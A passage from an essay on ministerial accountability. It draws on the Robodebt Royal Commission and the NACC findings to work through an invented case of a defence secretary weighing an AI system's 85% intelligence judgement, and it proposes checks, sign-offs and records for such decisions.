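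In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison quotes the passage that helps him most, the commission's finding that ministers were "expected to rely on the advice" of their departments. The commission blamed the departments for his failure to notice that the proposal was misleading, because they had not told him that he needed new legislation. It had also heard that officials had long used averaging as a last resort, which made the practice look less new to him.

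The two bodies were answering partly different questions. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether Morrison had been dishonest, whereas Holmes also considered whether he had done his job. But they also disagreed on whether he should have realised something was wrong. If a minister can always rely on what his department tells him, he has little reason to ask for more. Monash Lens complains that "I was not advised" then becomes an easy way to avoid responsibility.

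Morrison could reasonably say he relied on his department to determine whether the scheme was legal, but that is a much weaker excuse for not asking. He didn't need to understand data matching to ask whether a lawyer had approved the method and whether he could read the advice. Someone might have lied to him, but an investigator would then have had a specific lie to examine.

### What the rules require

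The Royal Commission recommended that agencies and Cabinet ministers who receive a proposal also receive any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. It also recommended that departments write down the assumptions behind the expected savings and let the finance department test them. By March 2026 the government had carried out the commission's recommendations on the budget process, according to the NACC. These rules are useful because they give a minister something specific to look for.

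The Royal Commission was more cautious about automation. It said the government should "consider" a consistent legal framework that would give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. The independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions when the corruption findings came out (Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026)).

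Even a good law of this kind would not fit a decision about war very well. A welfare recipient knows that the government has sent her a bill and can appeal, but a foreign government can't appeal against a secret assessment, and the public may not know for years that AI had any part in it.

The American intelligence agencies' AI directive is more relevant, but it binds the agencies, not the president who acts on the analysis. It also makes staff responsible for analysis they derive from AI, which could leave an analyst answering for a system he neither chose nor had time to test.

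### A minister and an 85% judgement

Suppose a British defence secretary receives a two-page paper. An AI system has concluded, with 85% confidence, that a hostile state has restarted a chemical weapons programme it gave up ten years ago. An ally wants Britain to join an air strike on the suspected plant in three weeks. All the details are invented.

The minister first checks how reliable the 85% figure is. Her analysts tell her that the system has given figures between 80% and 90% on 300 earlier questions with known answers, and was right on 252 of them, or 84%. This is a good record, but most of the questions were about elections and troop movements. Only nine were about hidden weapons, and the system got six of those right. Nine cases are far too few to measure its reliability on this subject, so nobody knows how much to trust the 85%.

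She then asks what the conclusion is based on. The file contains 40 reports, 14 of them from one defector. Given Butler's criticism of SIS, she should next ask who has checked that the defector had access to what he describes. The paper should give the answer beside the conclusion, where a busy reader will see it.

Some evidence is missing because the agency did not let the AI system read its most secret reports, so the minister asks whether anyone who has read them disagrees with the result. Other evidence is missing because it was expected but not found. The analysts would expect a working plant to need regular deliveries of certain chemicals. Satellite photographs show none, but they cover only one day in three. The analysts have to report both the lack of sightings and the gaps in coverage. If they write only that the state is good at hiding deliveries, they are repeating a mistake from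 2002.

To find out whether anyone disagrees, she asks who the government's chemical weapons specialists are and whether they have read the whole file. There are two, and one thinks the plant makes pesticide. She puts his view on the first page in his own words. A second AI model agrees with the first, but the two may make the same mistakes, so its agreement can't replace his opinion.

The analyst had asked the system, "What evidence shows that this state has restarted its chemical weapons programme?" Someone else now asks it fifty times what the plant is most likely to be making. The average probability for chemical weapons is 65%, which moves the judgement from "highly likely" to "likely" on the British scale, although nothing has happened in the foreign state. Without the defector's reports, the average is 50%. The analysts still have to make their own assessment, and they settle on "likely,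 with low confidence".

The minister also needs to know what would change this judgement. A neighbouring country can test river water downstream from the plant and have results in ten days. The analysts think the test would find traces 70% of the time if the plant is making weapons, and 5% of the time if it isn't. A clean sample would lower the probability from 65% to about 37%, and traces would raise it to about 96%. Before the test, she writes down that a clean result or the withdrawal of the defector's reports will require a new assessment before any strike. Chilcot's findings also suggest asking the ally why the strike can't wait at least ten days.

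If the sample contains traces, she has a much better case. If the government decides to act without waiting, she can still honestly say that the agencies think it likely, with low confidence, that the state is making chemical weapons, that one of the government's own specialists disagrees, and that she believes the danger justifies a strike. "I believe" is harmless there because it refers to her decision. She can't quote the 85% or say that intelligence has established that the state is making the weapons. The JIC's chairman reads the speech beforehand and tells her in writing if it goes further than the assessment.

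Each part of the work then needs a name.

| Part of the work | Who signs | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | The supplier, and the official who approved it | Its test results, and the subjects on which nobody has tested it |
| The file | The head of collection | Which sources it contains, who checked them, and what the system could not read |
| The reruns | An analyst who did not draft the paper | That the results of all the runs are there |
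| The assessment | The senior analyst | That he can defend the conclusion without relying on the AI's stated confidence |
| The public statement | The minister, after written advice from the JIC's chairman | That it claims no more than the assessment |
| The decision | The minister, and the Cabinet if it agrees | The reasons for acting, and for acting now |

The signatures would show which part of the decision rested on someone else's work, without reducing the minister's responsibility for it. Each person should also give reasons, because the letters of March 2003 recorded Blair's judgement that Iraq was in breach but not how he reached it. The analyst should be able to refuse to sign if he hasn't had time to check the paper, because otherwise he would take the blame for errors he had no chance to find.

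### Whether this becomes a ritual

A sceptic will say that the minister can't understand half the answers, so officials will learn which ones satisfy her and give those every time. Robodebt supports this objection. The checklist in its Cabinet proposal should have shown that the scheme needed new legislation. Nobody made sure that it did, and the incomplete checklist later helped to excuse the minister who relied on it.

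The objection is right about technical questions. A minister who asks how a neural network represents chemical plants will get an answer she can't use, and she may feel reassured just because she got one. But the minister in the invented case learned that the figure fell from 85% to 65% when someone reworded the question, that a specialist disagreed, and that the system had little track record on hidden weapons. Anyone who can run a department can understand those answers. She can't tell by herself whether they are true, so someone outside the drafting team has to do the reruns.

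A government could also test whether its checks had become a formality. It could occasionally plant a known mistake in an exercise paper, such as a report from a source the agency has already discredited, and count how often the checkers catch it. It could then count how often the questions delay or change a real decision. If officials have completed the form 40 times without delaying or changing a decision, either the papers are very good or the officials aren't really checking them.

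Urgency is a more serious difficulty, because if missiles might land tonight, the minister has no time for river samples. The agency can still test the system and record which subjects it is weak on months in advance, and fifty reruns may take only minutes. The minister may sometimes have to act on a judgement that nobody has checked, and the record should show that. But if she has three weeks to decide and the answer to most of her questions is "we don't know", she should treat the AI's judgement as a reason to look harder, not as grounds for an attack.

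### What a later inquiry would need

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But it had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rely heavily on emails and briefs. An inquiry into the invented air strike would need different records.

| Record | What an inquiry could learn from it |
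|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | Whether the system gives the same answer again |
| The full file as it stood that day, including reports later withdrawn | What the system and the analysts had to work with |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions and discarded attempts | Whether someone kept asking until the answer suited him |
| Every output, with the time | Whether the paper reported the usual answer or the most alarming one |
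| Each draft of the paper, with the name of whoever changed it | Where a caveat disappeared |
| The decision record, with dissents and advice on the speech | What the minister knew, and why she acted |

The model version is the easiest of these to lose, because an agency that rents a model over a network may have no copy. Its contract should require the supplier to preserve the version the agency used. Even a preserved model might be hard to run years later, so the outputs matter too. The records would have to last more than a decade. Chilcot reported 13 years after the invasion of Iraq, and the corruption findings on Robodebt came 11 years after the Cabinet submission.

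The Royal Commission recommended that agencies be required to record the decision and their reasons when they decide not to finalise draft legal advice. The same rule would suit AI outputs that an agency prefers not to use, because otherwise the agency could treat an unwelcome rerun of the analysis as a "test" and never show it to a minister.

Most of these records would be secret, and some would have to stay secret for years. The Royal Commission thought the label "Cabinet document" should no longer be enough to keep a document confidential, and that a government should have to identify a public interest in secrecy. There is often such an interest in intelligence work, since a prompt can reveal a source as easily as a report can. An inquiry with security clearance could still read the records in private.

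As well as the agency and the minister, an archive outside the agency's control should hold a copy made on the day of the decision. Wilson, one of the two officials in the corruption findings, concealed from the Ombudsman the legal advice that Robodebt was unlawful. This archived copy would make that kind of concealment much harder.
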